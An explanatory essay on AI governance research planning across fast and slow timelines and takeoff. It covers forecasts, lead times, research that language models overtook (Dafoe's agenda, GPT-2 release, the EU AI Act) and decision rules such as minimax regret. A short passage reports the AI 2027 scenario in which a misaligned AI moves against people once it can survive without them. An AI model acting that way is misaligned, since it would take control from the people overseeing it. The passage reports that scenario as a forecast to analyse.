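# How AI governance research can stay useful whether AI advances fast or slowly

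## What are timelines and takeoff, and why do they matter to governance research?

AI governance research studies how governments, companies and international bodies can make good decisions about artificial intelligence. Researchers produce analysis, such as a count of who owns the largest data centres or a legal opinion on liability when an AI system does harm. They also draft clauses for bills, testing standards and the terms of agreements between states. People in the field also set up institutions and teach students who go on to work in ministries and AI companies. In Forethought's *Broad Timelines*, the philosopher Toby Ord recalls that when he first met Allan Dafoe, about ten years ago, he did not know what Dafoe meant by "AI governance". Dafoe was trying to found the field then, and hundreds of people now work in it.

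Most governance research becomes useful months or years after it begins, and AI may have changed a great deal by then. How much it changes depends on two quantities that are easy to confuse: how soon powerful AI arrives and how fast it improves after that.

### Timelines and takeoff speed

Timelines are estimates of how long it will be until AI has transformative effects. Ord gives examples of such AI: AI that could take over from humanity if it were misaligned (pursuing goals its makers did not intend), AI that has made half of all people permanently unemployable, or AI that has doubled the global rate of technological progress. He chooses this high threshold because it is the one that matters for planning, since events are likely to disrupt any plan that matures after AI reaches it.

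Takeoff is the period in which AI goes from roughly human-level research ability to far beyond it. A fast takeoff lasts between a few months and about two years, and a slow one many years or decades. Ajeya Cotra, on the blog Planned Obsolescence, uses the labels differently, measuring takeoff by progress in physical technology such as batteries, materials and robotics. Her measure is how many years of progress, at the old human pace, each calendar year will bring once AI can do all the intellectual work of the scientists in those fields. On the fast view, AI improves its own software until it is vastly superhuman within months, and soon afterwards produces technology that human scientists would have needed centuries to develop. On the view Cotra calls slow, self-improvement becomes self-sustaining only once machines also do the physical work of making chips, yet the world still becomes unrecognisable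 within years. Many sceptics expect no takeoff, only somewhat quicker research.

Timelines and takeoff speed can vary independently, which gives four combinations.

| | Fast takeoff | Slow takeoff |
|---|---|---|
| Short timelines | AI takes over AI research within a few years and far outstrips people soon after. Governments meet it with roughly the laws and staff they have today. | AI matches human researchers within a few years, but takes a decade or more to go far beyond them. Much of the rule-making can happen during takeoff. |
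| Long timelines | Decades of modest progress end in a sudden jump. There is time to prepare, but little experience of the thing to prepare for. | AI improves and spreads over decades. Ordinary legislation has a fair chance of keeping up. |

Cotra suspects that many people who worry little about human extinction expect artificial general intelligence (AGI, meaning AI that can do the cognitive work of human professionals) very soon, but expect it to change the world slowly. Two people who both expect AGI by 2030 can therefore want opposite policies. If a six-month lead in AI becomes a centuries-long lead in weapons technology, the first country to build AGI could probably impose its will on all the others. If takeoff lasts decades, a six-month lead would matter much less.

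The four combinations are not equally likely, though. The usual argument linking early AGI to fast takeoff comes from Tom Davidson's *What a compute centric framework says about AI takeoff* (2023). Davidson measures takeoff as the time between AI that could readily do 20% of the cognitive tasks in the economy and AI that could do all of them. If full automation turns out to be fairly easy, AGI will arrive early. The gap in difficulty between those two points also can't be very wide, so developers will cross it quickly. Davidson's median guess was that training AGI with 2020 algorithms would take 10^36 arithmetic operations, and on that guess he put the probability of a takeoff in under a year at about 25%. With a median of 10^31 operations, the probability rose to about 40%.

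If the difficulty of AGI is held fixed, however, a slower takeoff means shorter timelines, because AI good enough to speed up research arrives well before AGI and brings it forward. In Davidson's model, making takeoff two years shorter delays AGI by three years. Sam Altman (2023), in *Planning for AGI and beyond*, gave another reason to pair short timelines with slow takeoff, which is that an early start leaves less "compute overhang", a stock of computing power that a new method could exploit all at once. He wrote that many at OpenAI thought this combination the safest. That belief also suits the company's commercial interest in building quickly, and one reader on the Alignment Forum objected that the release of ChatGPT had both shortened timelines and made coordination harder.

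Davidson's first effect probably matters more for someone assigning probabilities today, because the fixed-difficulty argument applies only to people who know how hard AGI is, and nobody does. Cotra also thinks slower takeoff probably goes with longer timelines. Evidence for shorter timelines should usually raise the probability of a fast takeoff too, but only somewhat.

### Two pictures of the next ten years

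The best-known group predicting a fast takeoff is the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group that published the scenario *AI 2027* in April 2025. Its *AI Futures Model* (2025) divides takeoff into stages. First, AI takes over all the coding at a leading company. Experiments then get built faster, but the supply of computing power for running them limits the gain. Next, AI acquires "research taste", the skill of choosing which experiments to run and learning from the results. When its taste matches that of the best human researcher, the company no longer needs human researchers, and AI does the work of improving AI.

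Automating AI research would not necessarily cause an intelligence explosion. New ideas get harder to find as research advances, so the outcome depends on how quickly AI's research taste improves. If it improves fast enough, each doubling of capability takes less time than the one before. In some of the group's simulations, AI goes from automated research to superintelligence in months. In others, the explosion loses momentum until more computing power becomes available. Eli Lifland, one of the forecasters, estimated a 30% chance of getting from automated coding to superintelligence in under a year and a 60% chance of doing so in under three years.

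In this scenario, the following decade depends on whether the AI is aligned. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* describes a misaligned AI that could move against people as early as 2030, once it has automated enough of the economy to survive without them. If alignment succeeds, power passes by default to a few dozen technology executives and members of the US executive branch, and people begin to settle space around 2030. Human institutions would have only the next few years to do most of what they are going to do.

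The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor see the same decade very differently. *AI as Normal Technology*, their essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, separates inventing AI methods from building products and from the spread of those products through society. Each step has its own speed limit. Electric dynamos had almost no visible effect on productivity for nearly 40 years after Edison opened his first central generating station, because factory owners first had to redesign their buildings and reorganise their workers. In medicine and criminal justice, safety concerns slow adoption further. A widely sold tool for predicting sepsis performed well in its maker's tests but missed two thirds of cases in hospitals. Even where adoption looks quick, people may not use the technology much. By August 2024, 40% of American adults had used generative AI, but it accounted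 for between 0.5% and 3.5% of working hours.

On the normal technology view, AI gets much better over the next ten years and work is gradually reorganised around it. More and more jobs consist of telling AI systems what to do and checking that they do it. Regulators deal with the risks sector by sector, as they did with aviation and food. Narayanan and Kapoor present this as the median outcome, but they give no probabilities and leave out military AI.

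The two groups back some of the same policies, but they disagree about where the important adoption happens. AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* argues that the boldest users set the pace. Hospitals may be slow to buy sepsis software, yet in one study 76% of doctors were already using ChatGPT for clinical decisions. More importantly, it argues, an intelligence explosion needs adoption only inside AI companies, which face little regulation and are better at using AI than anyone. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that even unlimited progress in AI methods would not transform society quickly, because the benefits and harms come from deployment. The disagreement therefore depends on whether AI built inside a company could get round the slow institutions outside it. The AI Futures Project thinks a superintelligence could, for example by persuading bureaucracies to cut red tape.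 Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that any AI will be much more capable than people assisted by AI, and predict that it will not be meaningfully better than trained humans at persuading people to act against their own interests.

In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) scored forecasts against 18 months of AI progress and found that superforecasters (people with the best records in geopolitical prediction) had underestimated it the most. AI experts did better but also underestimated it. This counts heavily against anyone who expected AI methods to stall, but less against Narayanan and Kapoor, whose case rests on what happens after the methods exist. They and those who expect fast progress in capabilities could both be partly right. Davidson guessed that AI would go from being able to do 20% of cognitive tasks to all of them in about three years,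 but that actual use of aligned AI would take about ten years to increase by a similar amount.

### How far forecasts spread, and how they move

The prominent forecast that predicts the earliest date is also one of the newest. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, written for the AI Futures Project and dated 10 November 2026, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) forecast that AI able to replace the best human AI researchers would likely arrive in 2027, barring a substantial deliberate slowdown. METR, which measures what AI systems can do, produced a rougher model, *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026). The table compares these forecasts with later dates, including those from a 2023 survey of AI researchers.

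| Forecaster | Milestone | Forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Lifland and colleagues, November 2026 | A company would rather have only AI researchers than the world's best human team without AI | Likely in 2027 |
| Lifland and colleagues, November 2026 | AI better than top human experts at virtually all tasks | 35–65% chance before 2028 |
| METR, February 2026 | AI does 99% of AI research and development | About 2032 |
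| Ord, 2026 | AI that could take over the world if misaligned, and that is doubling the rate of scientific and technological progress | Median 2038; 80% interval from 3 to 100 years |
| Ege Erdil of Epoch AI, quoted by Ord | Full automation of remote work | Median 2045 |
| AI researchers, 2023 survey | Unaided machines do every task better and more cheaply than workers | Median 2047 |
| AI researchers, 2023 survey | Full automation of every occupation | Median 2116 |
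| Narayanan and Kapoor, 2025 | Transformative economic and social effects | Decades |

The forecasts differ partly because they define the milestone differently. The automation of AI research could happen inside one company with few outsiders noticing, whereas everyone would notice a doubling in the rate of scientific progress. The survey deserves the least weight as a guide to dates because it is three years old and its answers shifted a great deal with the wording of the question. But real disagreement remains, and individual forecasters are also unsure. When Ord wrote, Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project, a leading voice for short timelines, had a median of 2030 for AI that matches top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks, with an 80% interval from 2027 to beyond 2050.

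Kokotajlo's median has also moved a long way. According to AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027*, it was 2027 in January 2025, 2028 in February, the end of 2029 in August and 2030 in November. Lifland's moved from 2031 in April 2025 to 2035 in November. These shifts came more from changes to the group's model than from events. The forecasters came to think that they had overestimated how much AI would speed up research before full automation.

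The forecast dates moved earlier again in 2026. AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved Kokotajlo's median for fully automated coding from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Lifland's from early 2032 to mid-2030, because coding agents had improved faster than either expected. Their medians for AI that matches top experts moved about a year and a half earlier. The August revision, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead's *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), changed the dates only slightly, but made explicit that they describe development going as fast as is technically feasible. The much larger jump in November came mainly from METR's estimate of how much AI is already accelerating one company's progress. Less than three months earlier, even the group's most aggressive model-based forecast had put the chance of seeing that much acceleration by November at less than 4%.

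These reversals call for caution about the November dates, which the forecasters published in a hurry and with a warning about possible modelling errors, but they don't justify assuming late dates instead. According to METR, changing a single assumption about whether progress on longer tasks gets easier can shift the AI Futures Project's date for automated coding from 2028 to 2049. Nobody has yet established which version of that assumption is right.

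### Lead time

Lead time is the time between when a piece of work starts and when it has an effect. Researchers can compare it with a forecast of AI progress to judge whether the work will be ready in time. The answer differs greatly between a memo, a law and a new field of research.

A policy memo takes weeks or a few months. If a researcher starts one in December 2026, officials can read it in early 2027, which is soon enough on nearly every forecast in the table. But there can be little time to spare, since one run of the AI Futures Project's model, adjusted to fit METR's estimate, has a median of February 2027 for the full automation of AI research.

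Statutes are slower. The European Commission proposed the EU's AI Act in April 2021, and the Act entered into force in August 2024, with many of its requirements set to apply later. A law proposed now on that schedule would enter into force in early 2030. Under the AI Futures Project's forecast, that would probably be years too late to shape the automation of AI research. Under Ord's forecast, the law would have close to a 90% chance of arriving before transformative AI, because his 80% interval starts at three years. If Narayanan and Kapoor are right, the law would arrive early in a long process, and legislators would have time to amend it.

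Judging by AI governance itself, founding a research field takes about a decade. A field founded today would mature around the end of 2036, shortly before Ord's median date for transformative AI, so on his numbers it has a little better than an even chance of being ready in time. Ord makes a similar calculation for a book, which he thinks needs about five years to have real impact. He puts the chance of transformative AI within five years at about one in five, so the book keeps about 80% of the value it would otherwise have. Whether to favour quicker work anyway depends partly on leverage, meaning how much good an effort does if a given scenario comes about.

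Work with a long lead time must also stay useful as the world changes. Ord points out that by 2035 the United States will be in the presidential term after next, other companies may lead in AI, and export controls on chips may have pushed China to build a strong chip industry. A proposal that depends on today's companies and officials could be ready before transformative AI arrives and still be useless.

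Takeoff speed determines how much governance work can wait until takeoff begins. If takeoff lasts a year, a government that starts work only then will have time for memos and emergency orders, but a law like the AI Act would need to be well under way already. If takeoff lasts fifteen years, the same government could pass such a law and amend it where it fails, and people who began their training when takeoff started could be running the agency that enforces it.

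## What happened to the governance research that large language models overtook?

Large language models are AI systems that learn from huge amounts of text to predict the next word. Between 2019 and 2023 they went from a research curiosity to products that more than a hundred million people used every week. Few governance researchers had planned for them. In 2018 most AI systems did one job each, and researchers took this for granted in much of their advice to governments and companies. Enough time has passed to assess the consequences of that mistake.

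### Planning for narrow AI

The field's best-known early plan is Dafoe's *AI Governance: A Research Agenda* (2018). Dafoe, then at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, published it six months before OpenAI announced the language model GPT-2. He described AI systems as narrow, meaning that each could solve a particular problem but could not generalise as broadly as a person. Some were far better than humans at certain games but failed on Winograd schemas, short puzzles that require common sense to tell what a pronoun refers to. Dafoe therefore wanted researchers to work out which transformative abilities might come first. AI that excelled at hacking, for example, would affect international politics differently from AI that excelled at detecting lies.

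He also wrote that if AI improved suddenly across a broad range of tasks, much of the proposed research on kinds and sequences of AI would be unproductive, because most of the important abilities would arrive together. One possible cause he listed was a "data overhang", in which the text of the internet already existed before any system could make use of it.

That is close to what happened. Developers applied one training method to more text with more computing power, and a single model could then translate, program and show a good deal of common sense. By the early 2020s such models could solve most Winograd schemas. Abilities still arrived unevenly, with models writing fluent prose years before they could do useful research. The order therefore did matter, but a list of separate narrow systems was a poor way to predict it.

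Other parts of the agenda aged well. Dafoe asked how performance grows with computing power and data, who holds those inputs, how rival companies and countries could avoid a dangerous race, and how outsiders could check that everyone kept to an agreement. None of these questions depends on AI being narrow. His premise about timing was also loose enough to still hold. He cited a survey in which the median AI expert gave about a 10% chance that AI would beat humans at every task within ten years. The AI Futures Project's latest forecast suggests that this was far too low, but even a 10% chance was a good reason to start work.

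*Reframing Superintelligence* (Drexler, 2019) proposed that general intelligence could come from a large collection of AI services that perform different tasks, including developing new services. Other writers had imagined superintelligence as a single agent pursuing its own goals. Drexler argued that general-purpose agents would offer no compelling value beyond what services could provide. A world of AI services would look fairly manageable to govern, since people could give each service a bounded task and use competing systems to check one another.

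Language models partly fit this picture. People use them as services, for bounded requests, but one model provides thousands of services because training a general model once and adapting it costs much less than building a separate system for each task. Suppose that a separate system costs $1 billion per task, while a general model costs $5 billion and each adaptation $10 million. Automating a hundred tasks then costs $100 billion with separate systems and $6 billion with a general model. Few companies can afford the initial cost, but one that has paid it can automate the remaining tasks quickly. A regulator who had prepared for thousands of independent developers would instead find a handful of companies whose models were used in thousands of products, and any flaw in a model would pass into every product built on it.

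Companies have also built general-purpose agents and found plenty of customers for them, which counts against Drexler's claim about the value of such agents. His account of how AI could improve itself has held up much better. He argued that automating AI research was the most direct path to an intelligence explosion, and that it didn't require an agent that rewrites its own code. The AI Futures Project's model of takeoff follows the same path.

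### GPT-2 and the rules for publishing research

OpenAI's staff had the opposite problem with GPT-2, because they saw what language models would become but expected the harm too soon. *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues, 2019) describes how OpenAI released the model in four sizes over nine months. The smallest, with 124 million parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), came out in February 2019 and the largest, with 1.5 billion, in November. OpenAI feared that people would use the larger versions to write fake news, impersonate others or fill social media with abuse. During the delay, its staff watched online forums for signs of misuse and gave four outside research groups access to study the risks. The staff found some talk of misuse, mostly from people with little technical skill, but hardly any attempts at it. They warned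 that they could not see what governments or sophisticated criminals were doing.

Jack Clark, one of the OpenAI staff involved, wrote in his newsletter *Import AI* in 2024 that every misuse OpenAI had listed did happen, but mostly with much better models released far later, and with less serious effects than he had expected. The most disruptive use so far was one OpenAI had not listed, the mass production of low-grade content to make money. Clark thought that he and his colleagues had pictured misuse by an organisation as skilled as their own, but that misuse actually spread once simple interfaces let anyone use the technology. This is a little hard on his former colleagues, because Solaiman et al. had warned in 2019 that an easy interface could let unskilled people misuse the technology, and that nobody could predict when this would happen.

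OpenAI's plan also assumed that one company could gain time by withholding a model. Students at two universities copied GPT-2 within months. One decided not to publish his version, but the others released theirs before OpenAI released its largest model. Clark suspects that the secrecy provoked the copying, and he counts Grover and CTRL, two other 2019 language models, as part of the reaction. The evidence for that is mixed, because Solaiman and colleagues say Grover's developers also released it in cautious steps. The fall in costs is harder to dispute. Clark estimated that training GPT-2 cost about $50,000 in 2019 and about $250 five years later, and Willison (2024), in *GPT-2 five years later*, put the later figure at around $20. With costs falling that fast, no developer could have kept a model of that size scarce for long.

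The argument over GPT-2 led to several years of work on publication norms, the customs that researchers follow when their results could cause harm. In 2020, NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, asked authors to describe the broader impact of their papers. Partnership on AI's *Managing the Risks of AI Research* (2021) made six recommendations to individual researchers, research leaders, and conferences and journals. These included reporting how much computing power a result took, considering harmful consequences earlier in a project, and reviewing risky papers separately.

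All this assumed that powerful AI would reach the world mainly through published research. Partnership on AI largely left product development out of its scope and listed common rules for deploying products as future work. Yet OpenAI had begun selling access to GPT-3 through an online interface in June 2020 while keeping the model private. When it described GPT-4 in March 2023, it left out the model's size and the computing power used to train it. Conference reviewers have little influence over a company that doesn't need to submit papers.

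Some of the ideas moved from papers to products. *Structured Access* (Shevlane, 2022) proposed that developers keep dangerous systems on their own servers, where they can restrict use and prevent modification. *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021), a report on general-purpose models, recommended audits during staged release and suggested that a neutral board choose who gets early access, so that auditors would not lose theirs for publishing unflattering results. Staged release remained fragile in practice. According to *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023), Stability AI planned to offer its image generator Stable Diffusion online before releasing the model, but someone leaked the model after 12 days.

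Clark still supports one recommendation from OpenAI's original GPT-2 announcement, that governments should measure AI systems' abilities and monitor their effects on society. He is now much warier of licences and other strong powers justified by forecasts of harm. Such rules would bind Anthropic, the AI company where he works, which is a reason for some caution about that conclusion. His account of what went wrong in 2019 is more persuasive because he is admitting a mistake.

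### Windfall profits and verifiable claims

Two proposals from 2020 depended much less on the kind of AI that companies would build. In *The Windfall Clause*, Cullen O'Keefe and colleagues proposed that AI companies promise in advance to give away a share of any extraordinary profits. A company whose annual profits exceeded 1% of world output, now over a trillion dollars, would owe a substantial part of the excess. The premise is that AI might make a few companies extremely rich, and that they will sign more readily while the money is hypothetical.

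Language models did not weaken this premise, and they probably strengthened it by concentrating development in a few companies. But no company has earned that much from AI, and the leading developers did not take up the clause. OpenAI had already adopted a cruder version of the idea in 2019, when it capped its first investors' returns at 100 times their money. Making the promise early was easier, but the promise also proved easier to abandon. OpenAI gave up the cap in its October 2025 restructuring, as it tried to raise enormous sums from investors.

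*Toward Trustworthy AI Development*, by Miles Brundage and dozens of co-authors, starts from the problem that outsiders cannot check AI companies' claims about safety. Its ten recommendations include independent audits, rewards for people who find flaws, shared records of incidents, and red teaming, in which testers attack a system to expose its weaknesses. It also calls for better ways to measure the computing power a project uses.

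Language models made much of this work more useful. OpenAI had more than fifty outside experts probe GPT-4 before its release, and EU law now requires adversarial testing and incident reports for the most capable models. Independent auditing has made less progress because companies in most countries can still decide whether to let auditors in and what to show them. The obstacles are the companies' reluctance and a lack of legal authority, which a better forecast of the technology in 2020 would not have removed.

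### How the EU rewrote its AI Act

The AI Act is the largest case because it was drafted as law for 27 countries. In April 2021 the European Commission proposed to regulate an AI system according to its intended purpose, meaning the use that its provider specifies in instructions and advertising. The proposal would ban a few practices, such as social scoring by public authorities. It classed systems as high-risk if they served as safety parts in products such as medical devices or had listed uses in areas such as hiring, education, lending and policing. Providers of high-risk systems would have to manage risks, check their training data, keep technical records and allow for human oversight.

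Regulating by purpose has advantages. A rejected job applicant has the same complaint whatever technique the software uses, and hiring rules do not have to change with each new technique. But the draft assumed that whoever builds an AI system knows what it will be used for.

Suppose a small firm builds a tool for ranking job applicants on top of another company's language model. Under the 2021 draft, the small firm is the provider of a high-risk system, so it must answer for the quality of training data it has never seen. The company that trained the model has few duties because its product is not intended for any particular use. If lawmakers had instead treated the model itself as high-risk because somebody might use it for hiring, its maker would have had to assess every use a customer might think of. Lawmakers moved between these positions in successive texts before settling on separate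 rules.

| Date | Text | Treatment of general-purpose AI |
|---|---|---|
| April 2021 | Commission's proposal | No specific rules |
| November 2021 | Draft by Slovenia, then chairing the Council of member states | Largely exempt; a company that offers a general system for a regulated purpose takes on the duties |
| December 2022 | Council's agreed position | High-risk duties for systems that customers could put to high-risk use, once the Commission has adapted them; exempt if the provider rules out all such uses |
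| June 2023 | European Parliament's position | Separate duties for makers of "foundation models", including risk reduction, data checks and documentation |
| December 2023 | Political agreement | Basic duties for all general-purpose models and further duties for those with "systemic risk" |

The Council reached its position six days after OpenAI launched ChatGPT, and the subject soon became one of the most contested parts of the law. In November 2023 France, Germany and Italy opposed binding rules for foundation models and proposed codes of conduct instead. France and Germany each had a promising developer to consider, Mistral and Aleph Alpha respectively. Parliament's negotiators walked out of one meeting over the issue. Parliament and the Council reached a deal in December after three days of talks, in which the other main dispute was police use of facial recognition.

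Under the final Act, every provider of a general-purpose model must keep technical documentation, give information to companies that build on the model, have a policy on copyright and publish a summary of its training data. For models with systemic risk, which the Act identifies mainly by their training compute, providers must also test for dangers, reduce them, report serious incidents and protect the models from theft. The rules based on purpose still apply, so the firm with the hiring tool is still responsible for it, but the firm can now get information it needs from the company behind the model.

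It is hard to say how much time the repair added. The Act took 39 months to become law after it was proposed, which was not unusually slow, since the EU's data protection regulation took more than four years. The dispute over foundation models clearly delayed agreement in the final weeks and may have taken up a few months of negotiation. The delay in protection mattered more to the public. The rules for general-purpose models began to apply in August 2025, more than four years after the first draft and 32 months after the launch of ChatGPT, and the Commission could not fine their providers until a year later.

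The loss of clarity is easier to see. The Act defines a general-purpose model as one that shows "significant generality" and can perform a wide range of tasks. Its preamble suggests that a model with a billion parameters would normally qualify, a threshold that even GPT-2 passes. In July 2025 the Commission issued guidelines that set a much higher threshold, based on training compute, and explained when a company that modifies someone else's model becomes a provider. Companies had two weeks to read them before the rules applied. The code of practice, which sets out how providers can comply, also came out that month, over two months late.

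The Commission could have avoided some of this. Nearly eleven months before the proposal, OpenAI had published its paper on GPT-3, which described one model doing dozens of different tasks. Even so, starting with a flawed draft was probably better than waiting. If the Commission had first proposed the law in January 2023, after seeing ChatGPT, and the process had taken the same 39 months, the law would have entered into force in April 2026. Instead, a bill was already under negotiation, and legislators who had spent a year and a half learning about AI could add a chapter to it.

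### Did the people outlast the papers?

*AI Governance: Opportunity and Theory of Impact* (Dafoe, 2020) explains why research with a wrong premise might still be worth funding. It starts from the important decisions that company heads, officials and diplomats will eventually make about AI, and counts research as valuable if it leaves them better able to decide well. On what Dafoe calls the product model, research does this by producing a written answer to a specific question. Research on a COVID-19 vaccine fits this model, because everyone knows what the finished product should do.

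On the field-building model, research is valuable mostly because it makes researchers more competent, brings in experts from other disciplines, gives young people training and jobs, and helps thoughtful people gain the standing to be heard. Dafoe guessed that perhaps 80% of the value of AI governance research came from such benefits. He thought that any detailed plan for the international control of AI written many years ahead was almost certain to fail, but that people who had tried to write one would be better prepared when a plan was needed.

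His example was nuclear weapons. H. G. Wells imagined atomic bombs in 1913 and helped the physicist Leo Szilard see the danger of an arms race. But the outcome of the attempt at international control in 1945 and 1946 depended on spying, quarrels over Eastern Europe, and the personalities of a few men. The most serious plan required scientists of Robert Oppenheimer's ability who were available and trusted. Nobody could have written that plan in 1913, though someone could have begun training the people who would write it.

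The careers of the people behind the overtaken work fit this account fairly well. Dafoe became the founding director of the Centre for the Governance of AI and, according to 80,000 Hours, now works at Google DeepMind. Clark co-founded Anthropic. Brundage advised OpenAI on policy until 2024, then set up an institute to promote auditing of advanced AI, one of the main ideas in his 2020 report. Irene Solaiman, who led OpenAI's report on GPT-2, later wrote *The Gradient of Generative AI Release*. Shevlane used the GPT-2 release as a case study in a doctoral thesis, *Artefacts of Intelligence*, and later led research at DeepMind on testing models for extreme risks. The institute that published both Dafoe's agenda and Drexler's report closed in 2024 after years of difficulty with the university, but the Centre for the Governance of AI, which had already become independent, carried on.

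The field also grew from very few people to its present hundreds. Dafoe's group had "almost a dozen" members when he appeared on the 80,000 Hours podcast episode *Allan Dafoe on trying to prepare the world*, and *GovAI Annual Report 2018* (Dafoe, 2018) described the field as in its infancy.

This supports the field-building model but doesn't show that 80% is right. Dafoe ran an organisation meant to build the field, so he had reason to rate such work highly. ChatGPT would have drawn money and students into AI governance even if nobody had written a research agenda in 2018. A job at an AI company shows that a person's skills are in demand, but not that the company makes better decisions because of them. Although the field had grown, the literature review *Advanced AI Governance* found that people inside and outside it still lacked a clear view of its different research programmes.

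The percentages also understate how much the two models overlap. Dafoe himself thought the best way to build the field might be to focus on doing good research. Brundage learned about auditing by working on a report that many people found useful. Someone who had spent those years forecasting the order in which narrow systems would arrive might have become better at forecasting in general, but learned less that a government could use in 2023.

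### What the surviving work had in common

These cases are not enough to estimate reliably how often such research survives. There are only a handful, and they are famous partly because their authors became influential or their ideas proved useful. Papers that language models made worthless in 2019 may have been forgotten. There is also no comparison group of research with correct premises, some of which must have failed too.

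Politics can also end a policy whose technical premise is sound. In January 2025 President Trump revoked President Biden's executive order on AI, which already covered large general-purpose models. The Windfall Clause failed for reasons of money and power. Counting every abandoned proposal as a forecasting failure would overstate the damage that wrong premises did.

Still, the parts that lasted concern problems that arise however AI works. A company knows more about its system than outsiders do, a harmful accident is worth recording, and governments need to know what the technology can do. The parts that became outdated fastest were built around a particular form of AI, such as systems with one purpose, or a particular way for AI to become public, such as research presented at conferences.

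It also helped if someone had the authority and the staff to make changes. Partnership on AI could issue model deployment guidance in 2023, and EU legislators could amend their bill, but OpenAI's staged release depended on other developers also choosing to hold back.

A wrong premise did much more harm once other people had built on it. Some researchers lost months of work on Dafoe's questions about narrow systems, but they could turn to something else. By the time language models exposed the gap in the AI Act's classification by purpose, 27 governments were already using it as the basis for negotiations, and companies will be working with both sets of rules for years.

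## How can research be chosen when nobody knows which scenario is coming?

Researchers have to choose assumptions when they start a project, often years before anyone can check them. Planning for the most likely scenario is simplest, but even that scenario can be improbable. In his essay for Forethought, Ord worked out what Kokotajlo's forecast at the time implied for US politics. Under that forecast, transformative AI had a 28% chance of arriving in the current presidential term, 35% in the next, 13% in the one after that and 24% later. Anyone who prepared only for the next term, the most likely one, would have had a 65% chance of preparing for the wrong term.

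Economists have a similar problem when they advise governments. Manski (2026), in *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories are Underdetermined*, criticises the "incredible certitude" of exact predictions that rest on unsupported assumptions. He blames incentives, because scientists reward strong new findings and the public rewards simple analyses with a clear recommendation. He would rather planners take the uncertainty into account when they make decisions. Several methods do this, and they differ in what a planner must know to use them.

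### Expected value

A planner can calculate a project's expected value by estimating what it would be worth in each scenario, multiplying each estimate by the scenario's probability and adding up the results. Suppose a funder can pay for one of three projects. The fast-takeoff bet might be emergency procedures for a government with only months to react. The slow-takeoff bet might be detailed licensing rules for AI in hospitals. The robust project might teach officials how to test AI systems. The table uses invented values and probabilities, with 0.4 for fast takeoff, 0.3 for medium and 0.3 for slow.

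| Project | Fast | Medium | Slow | Expected value | Maximum regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast-takeoff bet | 10 | 2 | 0 | 4.6 | 9 |
| Slow-takeoff bet | 0 | 5 | 9 | 4.2 | 10 |
| Robust work | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5.0 | 5 |

The fast bet's expected value, for example, is 0.4 × 10 + 0.3 × 2 + 0.3 × 0 = 4.6. Robust work has the highest expected value, although a funder who knew which scenario was coming could always do at least as well by choosing one of the bets.

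If the funder changes the probability of fast takeoff and splits the remainder evenly between the other two scenarios, robust work is the best choice only when fast takeoff is between 2/7 (about 29%) and 4/9 (about 44%) likely. The slow bet is best below that range, and the fast bet is best above it. The result also depends on the payoffs, because if robust work were worth 4 in every scenario instead of 5, one of the bets would beat it whatever the probability of fast takeoff.

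In practice, payoffs are at least as hard to estimate as probabilities. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a report from the research organisation RAND, gives both sides of a common argument for preparing early. If transformative AI arrives in the early 2030s and governments are unprepared, companies may deploy dangerous systems without safeguards. If it arrives in 2050, early preparation will still have produced trained staff and better ways to test AI. But premature rules can protect large companies from start-ups and discourage research, and nobody can count the inventions that never happened. Taken far enough, the argument for early preparation can also justify almost any amount of precaution. A funder who assigns a payoff of 10 to the fast bet has already made a judgement about these arguments, and about how much difference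 work on fast takeoff can make.

### Minimax regret

In 1951 the statistician Leonard Savage published a rule that needs payoffs but no probabilities. For each scenario, the planner finds the most valuable project and works out how far every other project falls short of it:

regret = value of the best project in that scenario − value of the chosen project

The planner then finds each project's largest regret and chooses the project for which it is smallest. In the example, the best available values are 10, 5 and 9. The regrets are therefore 0, 3 and 9 for the fast bet; 10, 0 and 0 for the slow bet; and 5, 0 and 4 for robust work. The largest regrets are 9, 10 and 5 respectively, so the planner chooses robust work.

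An older rule, maximin, considers only the worst result each option could have. According to *Econometrics For Decision Making* (2019), Savage called it "ultrapessimistic". Anderson and Zachary (2022), in *Minimax decision rules for planning under uncertainty*, explain why regret is usually more sensible. If every option does terribly in one disaster scenario, maximin picks whichever does slightly better there, even if that gives up large gains in every other scenario. Regret leaves out losses that no choice could have prevented. In AI governance, a takeoff too fast for any policy to help would therefore not affect the choice of project. When Anderson and Zachary drew random costs between 0 and 1 for three options in two equally likely scenarios, the regret rule led to an average cost of 0.329, compared with 0.343 for the rule based on worst costs.

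However, regret depends heavily on which scenarios the planner lists. If the funder deletes the slow scenario from the table, the fast bet's largest regret drops to 3, and a funder following the rule would choose it. Deleting a scenario amounts to giving it a probability of zero. Anderson and Zachary show that a few scenarios often determine the result, so planners trying to avoid arbitrary probabilities may end up relying on an equally arbitrary choice of scenarios.

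Adding an option that nobody would choose can also change the result. Suppose an applicant proposes a drastic emergency plan worth 15 in a fast takeoff but −5 in the other scenarios, where it would do harm. The funder rejects this plan under the rule because its largest regret is 14. But the plan raises the best available value in a fast takeoff to 15, which raises the largest regret of robust work to 10. The fast bet's largest regret is still 9, so the funder switches from robust work to the fast bet without learning anything new about AI.

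Herman Chernoff criticised Savage's rule on these grounds in 1954, and Anderson and Zachary warn that firms competing for public projects could exploit the flaw. In *Econometrics For Decision Making*, Manski replies that the flaw does not lead planners to choose dominated options. An option is dominated if some alternative does at least as well in every scenario and better in at least one. This is a good defence of the individual choice, but it's less reassuring for a funder whose applicants decide which options are considered.

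A funder who follows the rule also ignores evidence about how likely the scenarios are. The funder would still choose robust work after learning that fast takeoff had only a 1% chance, which would give the slow bet an expected value of about 6.9, or a 90% chance, which would give the fast bet an expected value of 9.1.

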